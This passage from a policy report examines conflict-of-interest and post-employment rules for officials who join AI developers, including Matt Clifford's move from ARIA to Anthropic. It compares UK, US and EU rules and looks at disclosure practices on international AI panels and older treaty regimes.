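The public record of his interests was also incomplete. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* reported that his public register listed direct shareholdings in 43 companies but left out others that he held through Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he co-founded. One was a share of a stake of about 12% in Accurx, a health technology company. He may have declared these holdings to the department privately, because a public register doesn't include everything in a declaration.

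The register of Clifford's interests was also late. He led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan from July to September 2024, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published his interests only in October, in response to a freedom of information request. When asked how many potential conflicts it had found, the department said in its *Response* (2024) that it had no total.

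The Business Appointment Rules, which restrict the jobs that officials take after leaving government, did not apply to Clifford's adviser post. The *Business appointment rules for Crown servants* (2025), in force when he left, covered civil servants and also special advisers (political appointees who help ministers), because special advisers count as temporary civil servants. Clifford was neither a civil servant nor a special adviser. The department described him as a "ministerial direct appointee", and the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament that the role was unpaid and he had been directly appointed. The Cabinet Office's guidance states that people in such posts "are not civil servants".

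Clifford's own terms barred him, for ten weeks after he left, from making investment decisions for Entrepreneur First and from advising it or any AI companies it had invested in. He also had to discuss with the permanent secretary any inside information that might affect his future investments. These terms were written for an investor and did not restrict which employer he could join or whom he could lobby. He planned to leave the adviser post at the end of July 2025 for family reasons, so the ten weeks would have ended that October. A senior civil servant who left on the same day would have been under the Business Appointment Rules until July 2027.

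### Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Clifford was still chair of ARIA a year after leaving the adviser post. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible for the agency, told Parliament that officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic. According to McDonald, the officials assessed the actual and perceived conflicts and decided they could manage them well enough for him to stay at ARIA.

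In August they agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and other measures would prevent the company from gaining an advantage from information he obtained at ARIA.

On 2 September it became public that Clifford would be Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. He would report to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the company's new chief global affairs officer, as part of a policy team of 70 people, according to The Stack. His work would include dealing with the British government, which he had represented at Bletchley in negotiations with companies and other governments.

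On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called Clifford's plan to keep both posts "a clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

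Clifford decided on 6 September to resign as ARIA's chair and announced it the next day. He said he didn't want his new job at Anthropic to distract from the agency's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, since he could have responded to the pressure without a formal request.

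The business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For those two months, McDonald set out these restrictions:

- Clifford had to stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that could benefit Anthropic disproportionately.
- He could not use information from ARIA to help Anthropic, and ARIA had to avoid sharing sensitive information about the company or the AI sector inappropriately.
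- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and Clifford had to stay out of papers and discussions about possible ones.
- He could not use his position at ARIA to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He had to raise concerns if Anthropic took a public position that could conflict with his duties at ARIA.

ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these measures.

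### Were the safeguards enough?

In its defence, the government said officials had followed the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and had kept the August safeguards under review. McDonald was confident that the later restrictions would manage any conflicts during the short transition. Anthropic said that Clifford would recuse himself from matters involving the company, and that ARIA's executive, not its chair, decided on procurement and spending on individual programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). ARIA already had a commercial licence for Anthropic's technology. Anthropic told the news site Sifted that Clifford was not involved in those commercial discussions and could not see them, and that ARIA's executive was using outside lawyers.

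Nobody has produced evidence that Clifford misused his position. A chair who doesn't run an agency day to day can stay out of individual contracts more easily than its chief executive. If Anthropic's licence had been the only conflict, the safeguards might have been adequate.

The information Clifford received as chair was harder to manage. Tom Darling, a campaigner, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026) that Clifford would have access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year. Clifford could keep every document secret and still remember which research looked promising. Recusal also works poorly at an agency that funds a lot of AI-related work, because a chair who stays out of all of it can't supervise much of what the agency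 does.

The timing is also a problem, because officials had more than a month to consider the conflict before the public learned of it when the job was announced. McDonald's letter gives the date officials found out, but not when Clifford began discussing the job with Anthropic. The American conflict law would treat a prospective employer's interests as relevant from the start of job negotiations.

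The department also misjudged how the arrangement would look, although its assessment was supposed to cover perceived conflicts. On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked in a letter what weight officials had given to appearances and whether the government would publish the assessment (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). Eleven days later, McDonald summarised the assessment and the safeguards in his reply to Onwurah but did not include the full assessment.

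McDonald also did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. He said only that he had asked officials to consider strengthening the department's processes for managing conflicts of interest. Without a test for when recusal is enough, people who want to hold both a public post and a company job can't know in advance whether the government will allow it.

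## What limits apply to officials who leave for an AI developer?

British, American and EU rules all limit how officials can lobby their former government for a year or two after they leave. The rules do much less to restrict former officials from advising a company internally or lobbying other governments, and both could matter more in international talks. Breaking the American rules is a crime, but a British official who ignores the British ones risks little more than bad publicity.

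### Who has to apply in the UK

The UK's Business Appointment Rules, which date from 1975, apply to former ministers and civil servants. They are meant to stop people in office from doing favours for a future employer, and to stop companies from exploiting the confidential information or government contacts of the people they hire.

The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* require former ministers to seek advice on any job they want to take within two years of leaving office. They normally can't lobby the government during that time, and former Cabinet ministers must normally wait at least three months before starting a new job. The adviser can recommend a wait of up to two years or, in exceptional cases, say that a job is unsuitable.

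The rules for officials depend on rank. Permanent secretaries and directors general, the two highest grades, and special advisers of the same standing must apply for approval before taking any job within two years of leaving. The rules also cover directors and deputy directors for two years, and more junior staff usually for one. According to *Business appointment rules for Crown servants*, these lower grades need to apply only in some cases, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years of service or have seen its competitors' commercial secrets.

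The rules cover fixed-term staff, including the UK AISI's specialists on 24-month appointments. A tester who wants to join OpenAI would almost certainly have to apply to the department, because the institute deals with OpenAI and also tests its rivals' models. The department could approve the move, attach conditions, impose a waiting period or advise against it. According to the guidance, conditions can't always deal with the risk from commercially sensitive information, so a department could tell a tester who had examined Anthropic's unreleased models that a job at OpenAI would be inappropriate.

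Nobody outside government can tell how often this happens at the institute, because departments publish their advice only for deputy directors and above, and most of the institute's technical staff are probably more junior.

The guidance is more lenient with people returning to a former profession, since they had experience of it before joining the government. This leniency makes sense for skills they already had, but not for anything an engineer learned about rivals' models while working at the UK AISI.

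An official earning £145,000 a year would also lose £72,500 by waiting six months without pay. Departments should first try to find other work for people who have to wait, and can consider paying them if there is none.

The lobbying ban allows some contact. A former official can't ask for a meeting, make introductions or promote the company's position, but can answer the government's questions and contribute to formal consultations. A former tester could therefore explain a developer's new model to old colleagues who asked about it.

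### Who enforces the British rules

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials until it closed on 13 October 2025. Nick Thomas-Symonds, the Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that its work on former ministers would pass to Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. The Civil Service Commission took over ACOBA's work on senior officials and special advisers. The Commission also audits departments' decisions about lower grades, which provides some outside scrutiny of moves that the public can't see.

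Magnus had considered 61 applications by the end of March 2026, according to the annual report of the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026). Of the 54 that arrived after the changeover, 36 needed the fuller of two review processes, which took an average of about 15 working days to produce provisional advice.

The new system has one extra sanction for ministers. After a serious breach, the prime minister can ask them to repay their severance payment of three months' ministerial salary, or roughly £17,000 for a Cabinet minister. That is little compared with what an AI developer can pay. The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* adds that the government would need new legislation to force repayment.

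The Commission can publish details of a senior official's breach on its website and in its annual report. A July 2026 review by the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a separate body, identified the lack of meaningful sanctions as a weakness, as Allott (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*.

Publicity can still deter well-known people and companies that want good relations with the government. Matt Clifford, for example, gave up his post at ARIA within days of public criticism. Engineers who are unknown to the public have less to fear from publicity.

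### The letters to Sunak and Booth-Smith

Shortly before ACOBA closed, it advised on two moves from Downing Street to Anthropic. Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's former chief of staff, took a full-time job in external affairs. Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser about 15 months after leaving office, and said he would give the pay to charity.

Sunak and Booth-Smith had both attended the May 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) to Sunak says he never met Anthropic alone while he was prime minister, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. The committee didn't think the job could reasonably be seen as a reward. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Booth-Smith, ACOBA considered the same risk limited. He said he had observed the meeting without speaking, and he later applied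 for a job Anthropic had advertised.

ACOBA attached five conditions to Sunak's job and six to Booth-Smith's.

| Subject | Sunak | Booth-Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged information from office | No use of it, with no end date | The same |
| Lobbying the UK government | None for two years | The same |
| Bids and contracts with the UK government | No advice on them for two years | The same |
| Content of the job | For two years, only advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that doesn't conflict with his time as prime minister | For two years, no advice on policies he was specifically involved in, or to clients he had dealt with in office |
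| Other contact with the UK government | For two years, he must not initiate any for Anthropic | For two years, none for Anthropic, unless the government starts it |
| Foreign governments | No condition | For two years, no lobbying of contacts he made in office to win business |

The conditions on dealings with the UK government are strict and nearly identical for Sunak and Booth-Smith. Sunak is allowed to do a narrower range of work, perhaps because a prime minister is responsible for all government policy. Booth-Smith had to avoid only the policies and clients he had specifically worked with.

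The only condition covering dealings with foreign governments applies to Booth-Smith, whose job included finding new organisations across Europe with an interest in Anthropic's work. He could not use foreign ministry contacts he knew from Downing Street to sell Anthropic's models. But he could approach officials he had never met, or ask an old contact to support Anthropic's view in AI talks, because the condition covers only attempts to win business through such contacts.

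Sunak said his role was internal, and the condition on its content leaves little room for lobbying abroad. But the condition lets him advise Anthropic on geopolitics, such as by explaining how he expects other governments to behave at an AI summit, as long as he doesn't use confidential information from his time in office.

ACOBA applied rules meant to protect the integrity of the British government, so it had no particular reason to protect other countries from lobbying. But the UK has an interest in what its former leaders do abroad. A former official who persuaded another government to oppose the British position in AI talks could harm the UK without contacting any British official.

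The two-year periods start when a person leaves office, not when they join the company. Sunak left office in July 2024 and joined Anthropic in October 2025, so his two-year conditions applied for only about nine months of the job. Booth-Smith's applied for about a year. Since July 2026, only the ban on using privileged information has applied to either man.

A good argument for starting the period at departure is that information and contacts lose value over time. In Sunak's case, ACOBA noted that 14 months had passed since he last had access to government information, and that the government and the wider political situation had changed. A former prime minister's relationships with foreign leaders may last longer, since they don't depend on his party staying in power.

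Anthropic promised in writing to comply with both letters and to have other staff deal with the UK government. It had hired a UK policy specialist for this. The conditions therefore keep two former insiders out of Anthropic's lobbying of the UK government, but they don't restrict the lobbying itself.

### What American law forbids

The main American law is section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which makes certain activities a crime for former officials. Officials don't have to apply for permission to take a job.

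Its longest ban applies to everyone who has worked for the executive branch, including part-time advisers. If they worked personally and substantially on a "particular matter" that involved specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation, they cannot try to influence federal officials about it on someone else's behalf for as long as the matter lasts.

Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic illustrates these limits. As director of the American institute, she oversaw its testing agreement with the company. That agreement is probably a particular matter, so she couldn't contact federal officials on Anthropic's behalf to renegotiate it. But she could work for Anthropic from the day she left government, and could talk to officials about many other subjects once any shorter bans had ended.

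A related two-year ban covers matters involving specific parties that were under an official's responsibility during their last year in government, even if the official never worked on them. For a director of the institute, this would probably include tests that staff ran on any developer's models.

Senior officials face an extra one-year ban on asking their former department for any official action on someone else's behalf. It applies mainly to officials paid above a threshold, which was about $195,000 in 2025. For the most senior officials, such as Cabinet secretaries, the ban lasts two years and also covers requests to top officials in other departments.

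All these bans apply to contact with the government. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* explicitly allows help behind the scenes. In one of its examples, a former official joins a contractor she used to oversee and writes a paper advising it on whom to approach at her old agency and what to say. This is legal as long as she doesn't deliver the message herself or intend officials to know that it comes from her.

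The contact bans don't cover Congress either, so Tarun Chhabra could testify to a Senate subcommittee while working for Anthropic, less than a year after the Biden administration ended.

Another exception lets former officials pass on purely scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts. A former tester from the American institute could use it to explain a developer's test results to old colleagues, but not to argue for the model's release.

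Presidents have sometimes made their appointees sign ethics pledges that go further than the law. President Biden's pledge extended the senior officials' one-year ban to two years and restricted some behind-the-scenes help with lobbying. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 and doesn't appear to have replaced it.

### Foreign governments and treaty talks in American law

For a year after they leave, senior American officials can't represent a foreign government or political party before US officials, or help one influence them. The ban is permanent for former US trade representatives. This restriction wouldn't normally cover work for a foreign AI company, because it applies only to governments and parties.

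The rule protects American officials from lobbying, as the British rules protect British ones, so it doesn't stop a former US negotiator from asking the Japanese government to support OpenAI's preferred definition of a frontier model. It would apply, though, if the negotiator helped Japan change the American position.

Section 207 also has a special rule for treaty negotiations. It applies to people who took a personal and substantial part in ongoing talks during their last year in government and saw protected information about them. For a year after leaving, they can't use that information to represent, help or advise anyone else on the talks. Unlike the contact bans, this rule covers advice a person gives inside a company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *One-year restriction on any former employee's representations, aid, or advice*, the rule expires early if the talks end.

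But the law covers very little of today's AI diplomacy. It defines a "treaty" as an agreement that needs the Senate's consent. Summit declarations don't need it, and neither does the understanding on military AI that the US reported after its talks with China. The law also applies only to information that the department has designated as exempt from public disclosure. In January 2025, the regulation still had no text under its headings for definitions of terms such as "ongoing trade or treaty negotiation".

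AI talks could instead come under the permanent ban, which applies only to particular matters with specific parties, according to a guide from the Department of the Interior. Whether an international agreement qualifies is a case-by-case judgement under American ethics rules. An agreement about one piece of territory is more likely to qualify than one that covers many different issues.

*Bilateral Trade Agreements as Particular Matters* (Office of Government Ethics, 1990) discusses whether a trade agreement between two countries counts as a particular matter, and whether a renegotiated agreement is still the same matter. A broad declaration on AI safety by dozens of countries probably wouldn't qualify, but a narrow agreement between the US and China on their channel for AI incidents would be a closer case.

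### The EU's power to forbid a job

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations works more like the British system but has legal force. For two years after leaving, former staff must tell their institution about any new job, paid or unpaid. If the job is related to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions.

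The Commission can therefore stop a specialist at the AI Office from joining a developer whose models the office supervises. The rules also apply to contract agents, who will fill the office's next round of posts. If the Commission doesn't reply within 30 working days, the job counts as approved.

Senior officials are normally also banned for 12 months from lobbying staff of their former institution about matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service. Each institution must publish a yearly list of the senior cases it has assessed, so, as in the UK, the public learns more about moves by senior managers than by technical specialists.

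Former staff who break the rules can face disciplinary action, including a temporary cut to an EU pension they are already receiving. The pension cut is a weaker threat to an engineer in her thirties who worked at the AI Office for three years, because she would not be receiving a pension yet.

### The rules side by side

| Who | How long | What the rules restrict | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: former ministers | Two years | Any new job without advice; lobbying the government | Published letter; request to repay severance |
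| UK: top two grades of officials and equivalent special advisers | Two years | Any new job without approval; lobbying the government | Published details of the breach |
| UK: other civil servants | One or two years, depending on grade | Certain jobs without approval, with conditions that vary | No legal penalty under the rules |
| US: all executive branch staff | As long as the matter lasts | Contacting federal officials about specific-party matters they worked on | Fine or prison |
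| US: all executive branch staff | Two years | The same for matters under their responsibility in their last year | Fine or prison |
| US: treaty negotiators | Up to one year | Using protected information to advise others on the talks | Fine or prison |
| US: senior officials | One year; two for the most senior | Seeking official action from their former department, and from other top officials if they were among the most senior | Fine or prison |
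| US: senior officials, including the most senior | One year | Helping foreign governments to influence US officials | Fine or prison |
| EU: all staff | Two years | Related jobs that the institution forbids or limits | Disciplinary action |
| EU: senior officials | One year | Lobbying their former institution on their own recent work | Disciplinary action |

A former US official who breaks section 207 can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five if the breach was wilful, but section 207 covers only a narrow set of activities. The British and EU rules can restrict almost any part of a new job, because officials can write conditions for each case.

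### A negotiator who leaves in the middle of talks

Suppose a senior technical adviser is helping several governments agree on which AI models count as "frontier" models. She leaves her post on 31 March 2027, halfway through the talks, and wants to start work at an AI developer the next day. The company hopes the definition will leave out its cheaper models.

If she worked for the US government, she could start on 1 April. Assuming her salary was above the threshold, she couldn't ask her former department to support the company's definition until 31 March 2028. But she could write the company's arguments on her first day, and a colleague could present them without mentioning her. She could also defend the definition in front of American officials on a panel at the Geneva summit in June, if the event was large, many of the people in the audience weren't American officials, and no US agency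 sponsored it.

Her most valuable knowledge might be which wording the Americans would accept. If the talks were about a treaty that needed the Senate's consent, it would be a crime for her to use protected information about the talks to advise the company, for a year or until the talks ended. If the governments were drafting a joint declaration instead, section 207 wouldn't stop her from giving this advice privately, though she would still have to keep classified information secret.

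She could also go to Tokyo and ask Japan's negotiators to adopt the company's definition. But if she advised them on how to persuade the Americans, she would risk prosecution. In practice, the request and the advice would be hard to separate, because Japan's support would be useful to the company partly for putting pressure on the US.

A British deputy director in her position would need her department's approval before accepting the job. The department could make her wait until March 2029 or tell her the job was unsuitable. If it approved the job on Booth-Smith's terms, she couldn't lobby the British government or advise the company on the policy she had helped develop. She could still ask a Japanese negotiator she knew from the talks to support the company's definition, because she wouldn't be seeking business. The rules set no legal penalty for ignoring the conditions, but the Official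 Secrets Act might apply if she revealed confidential positions.

If she had negotiated for the European Commission, it could forbid her from taking the job until March 2029. If it allowed the move, and she was senior enough for the lobbying ban to apply, she couldn't lobby Commission staff about the definition until March 2028. Unless the Commission added a condition, she could lobby the French and German governments for the company straight away, and they could press the Commission to change the EU's position.

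## What rules cover national delegations and international expert panels?

States choose their own delegates, and their ethics rules seldom require them to tell other states where those delegates used to work. Expert panels usually ask members about their interests, but the two main international reports on AI include little about the answers. Among older treaties, parties to the tobacco treaty try to keep industry employees out of the talks, while parties to the ozone treaty rely on industry experts.

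### What a delegation has to reveal

A government that sends delegates to a UN conference normally provides a letter of credentials, which names them and confirms that they may act for it. The conference checks that the letter comes from the right authority, but does not check where the delegates have worked. No published rule seems to require more than this at the AI summits or in the US–China dialogue.

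Other states can find out some of this information for themselves. Senior American officials, for example, file financial disclosures that anyone, including a foreign diplomat, can request, but more junior specialists usually file confidential ones. A LinkedIn profile might show that a technical adviser left OpenAI last year, but not whether she still owns shares or has agreed to stay out of certain decisions.

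Suppose she tells the other delegations that a proposed safety test is impractical. Her own government may know about her shares and take them into account, but Japanese or Brazilian delegates may not know about them and have no power to make her step aside. They may also struggle to check her claim. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

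### The UN's scientific panel

The panel behind that report has 40 members, who assess research on non-military AI. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees can't serve, but company employees can.

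Negotiators changed the disclosure duty between drafts. An early draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft made disclosure compulsory and dropped those three adjectives. The final duty is firmer but may be narrower. For example, a researcher who left a developer three years ago and sold her shares might decide she has no conflict to report, even if others would perceive one.

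Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The United Nations' *Panel Members* also lists Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models, and Román Orús, a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. That makes at least six of the 40 members, or 15%. The seats are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members have to earn a living elsewhere.

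Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. They disagreed about how independent it should be from governments. Developing countries wanted states to have some say over how the panel was run, and richer countries strongly opposed this. Governments could not settle the details, so they left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. In the comparable UN-backed bodies on climate and biodiversity, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

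The panel has some safeguards. Members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission" and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Under rules that the UN General Assembly (2002) adopted for such experts and certain officials, the secretary-general judges whether a particular fact creates a conflict of interest. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that candidates' declarations were assessed before nomination, and that measures including recusal were agreed where necessary. But the panel's first report doesn't state which members, if any, stood aside from which topics, so readers can't tell whether employees of frontier AI companies helped to write its finding that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models.

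Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the panel's report for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and for including no declarations of members' interests. They note that the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' disclosure forms, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The AI panel's confidentiality is not unusual in itself. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, also keeps its disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

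Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They also point out that the report relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. No declaration form would fix this problem, and a panel of professors with no company ties could have it too, because companies produce much of the evidence.

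Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (September 2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a job at the company, and it isn't evidence that anyone changed a finding. But a form that covered only employers and shares would miss it.

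Another UN-backed body, the AI for Good Global Commission, openly includes technology executives, who are clearly not there as independent scientists. The commission was due to meet for the first time in July 2026. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is co-chair, and Common Dreams reported that the members include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. Salesforce therefore has its chief executive on this commission and its chief scientist on another UN-backed AI body.

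### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report came out of the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired both editions. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out its principles, including that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs".

In practice, this has mostly meant listing affiliations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name an institution for most of the second edition's writers, and none is listed as working for a frontier AI developer. But a list of current affiliations leaves out shares, grants and past jobs. Girish Sastry, for example, is listed as "Independent", although he co-wrote the 2020 paper on GPT-3 while at OpenAI. There appears to be no public register of contributors' interests.

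The list of informal reviewers omits their affiliations. It includes Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, who was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust by the time of publication. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also reviewed the text openly, as companies. Reviewers can only comment, and the writers decide what to change. The UK government says that industry and government had no influence over the content of the first edition. Taken literally, this is probably too strong, since the writers considered industry comments and used them where they thought it necessary.

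Governments have more formal roles in the process than companies do. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the advisory panel's members. The UK AISI provides part of the secretariat, which has advised the chair on whom to recruit as writers. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides, and members can have their disagreement noted in the report.

Bengio's position shows that non-company ties are also worth declaring. Kahl reports that the British government planned to give Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract to support the report, without competition. Bengio also advises the UK AISI's Alignment Project, which awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, his nonprofit. A minister told the House of Lords that the project's advisers have no role in choosing who gets grants, but didn't answer a question about their declarations and recusals. Kahl presents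 these as questions for the institutions and does not accuse Bengio of anything.

According to Kahl, Bengio also sits on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission publishes the declarations of interest of that panel's experts, so the public should be able to read his. The UN panel he co-chairs did not include any declarations of interest in its report.

The network of AI institutes doesn't appear to have published any conflict-of-interest policy. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, warned that admitting AI companies might cause "real or perceived industry capture". Excluding companies doesn't remove this risk, because the institutes' own specialists may have come from them. When the network drafts testing guidance, each institute relies on the others' domestic rules, which vary widely.

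### Four older regimes

| Regime | Main rule on outside ties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco control treaty | States should not put industry employees on delegations | The industry's interests conflict with public health |
| UN climate talks | Participants must disclose their affiliations | Others should know whom a participant works for |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Industry experts can join technical panels if they declare their interests | Governments need the industry's knowledge |
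| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Staff can't hold conflicting financial interests, but states can lend experts | Staff need specialist skills and see confidential information |

### Tobacco: keeping the industry out

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires members to protect their public health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. The 2008 guidelines for doing so are based on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. Under these guidelines, states should not nominate anyone who works for the industry, or for a group that furthers its interests, to a delegation. People who apply for government jobs in tobacco policy should declare any past work for the industry, and officials who plan to join the industry should tell their institution.

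The guidelines are not binding, and states have found ways around them. China's delegations have included officials from the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which is closely tied to the country's state-owned cigarette maker. Reuters reported in 2017, citing internal company documents, that Philip Morris International wanted more delegates at the treaty's meetings to come from outside health ministries. A sympathetic trade official could serve a company's interests on a delegation without being its employee.

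The best argument for applying this model to AI is that a few rich companies would bear most of the cost of a strict agreement, so they have a strong reason to weaken it. A ban on current employees would also have fairly small drawbacks. It would exclude someone in a dual role or on secondment from a developer, but a state could still send a former DeepMind researcher like Geoffrey Irving.

The comparison with tobacco fails because governments share more interests with AI developers and rely more on their knowledge. Public health improves when people buy fewer cigarettes, whereas most governments want their citizens to use more AI. Developers also support some safety rules, such as the Seoul commitments. A health ministry can tax cigarettes and ban advertising without a tobacco company's help, but writing a test for a frontier model is much harder without anyone who has worked on one.

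### Climate: letting them in with a label

Fossil fuel companies have attended the UN climate talks for decades, sometimes as members of national delegations. In 2023 the talks' secretariat began requiring participants to disclose their affiliations at registration. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 2,456 fossil fuel lobbyists at that year's conference, compared with 636 the year before. Better disclosure probably explains part of the increase, though the conference was also much larger.

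The rule has been weakest for national delegations. Transparency International found that 54% of national delegation members at the 2025 conference either withheld their type of affiliation or picked a vague category such as "guest". That year the secretariat asked participants to disclose who was paying for them to attend, but exempted government delegates.

This model is attractive for AI because states might accept it. They would keep the right to choose their delegates, and smaller countries would learn something about the people giving them technical advice. The model would suit large events such as the Geneva summit in 2027.

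But a label showing only someone's current employer would reveal little about the revolving door. A former OpenAI engineer who now works for the Commerce Department would appear as a Commerce Department official. To be of much use, the form would have to ask about past jobs and any shares people still hold. Disclosure alone also does little to change what happens in the talks. Fossil fuel lobbyists still attend climate talks, even though campaigners now have better figures on them.

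### Ozone: relying on the industry's experts

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its technical panels advise governments on which uses of a chemical have a workable substitute, and many of their members have come from companies that make or use those chemicals. Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests every year, including any company funding for their work on the panels. The treaty's secretariat publishes the disclosures, and a member with a conflict can be asked to stand aside.

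In the 1980s, electronics firms used a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) to clean circuit boards. Engineers at those firms knew better than any regulator whether soap and water, or a soldering method that needed no cleaning, could replace it. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that expert panels with members like these helped governments tighten the Montreal Protocol by showing that companies could make reductions faster than governments had assumed. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

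The record is worse on methyl bromide, a pesticide. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau argues that the treaty's exemptions protected American strawberry growers who wanted to keep using it. Industry knowledge helped the treaty less when an important group of users preferred the old chemical.

The ozone panels are the strongest precedent for letting AI developers' staff advise governments. Their record suggests that experts with obvious commercial ties can help make rules stricter, as long as those ties are public. The UN's AI panel also admits company employees and makes them disclose their interests. The main difference is that the ozone panels publish the disclosures.

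The comparison has two problems. Governments had already agreed to phase out the ozone-depleting chemicals, so the experts only had to advise on how and how fast. No such agreement exists on AI, and advice about which models are dangerous can easily become advice about whether to have rules at all. The ozone panels could also set one group of companies' experts against another's. Electronics firms had no particular loyalty to CFCs, and chemical companies hoped to sell the substitutes. The companies that know most about frontier AI also sell it. Independent evaluators and large business customers could provide some balance, but they know less about how developers train their models.

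### Nuclear energy: guarding secrets

The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Its staff can't take instructions from governments, reveal industrial secrets they learn at work, or hold a financial interest in a business that could benefit from their position. The agency also uses "cost-free experts", whose governments lend and pay for them.

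Heavy reliance on staff lent by governments caused serious trouble for the UN commission that looked for banned weapons in Iraq in the 1990s. Its reputation collapsed after reports that the United States had used it to spy on Iraq. When the UN replaced the commission, it employed the new body's staff directly.

A state can refuse a particular IAEA inspector, which protects it from someone it suspects of spying but can also obstruct the agency's work. In 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it.

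If governments ever set up an international body to test frontier models, the IAEA's staff rules would be a good guide, because the testers would see secrets worth billions to a rival company or country. An engineer on loan from OpenAI could hardly inspect an unreleased model from DeepSeek. Even an engineer on loan from the US government might be unacceptable to China.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can draw on experts outside private companies. Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, and Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, has trained the agency's inspectors for decades. No government laboratory has comparable experience of building frontier AI models. The IAEA's inspectors also have legal rights of access under its agreements with individual states, while most cross-border testing of AI models still depends on companies' consent.

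### Which model fits depends on the talks

The ozone model fits scientific panels best, because their members assess evidence and don't negotiate on anyone's behalf. It also fits talks about how to test models, where most questions are technical and developers share at least some of the governments' aims. The IAEA's rules suit people who handle other companies' secrets.

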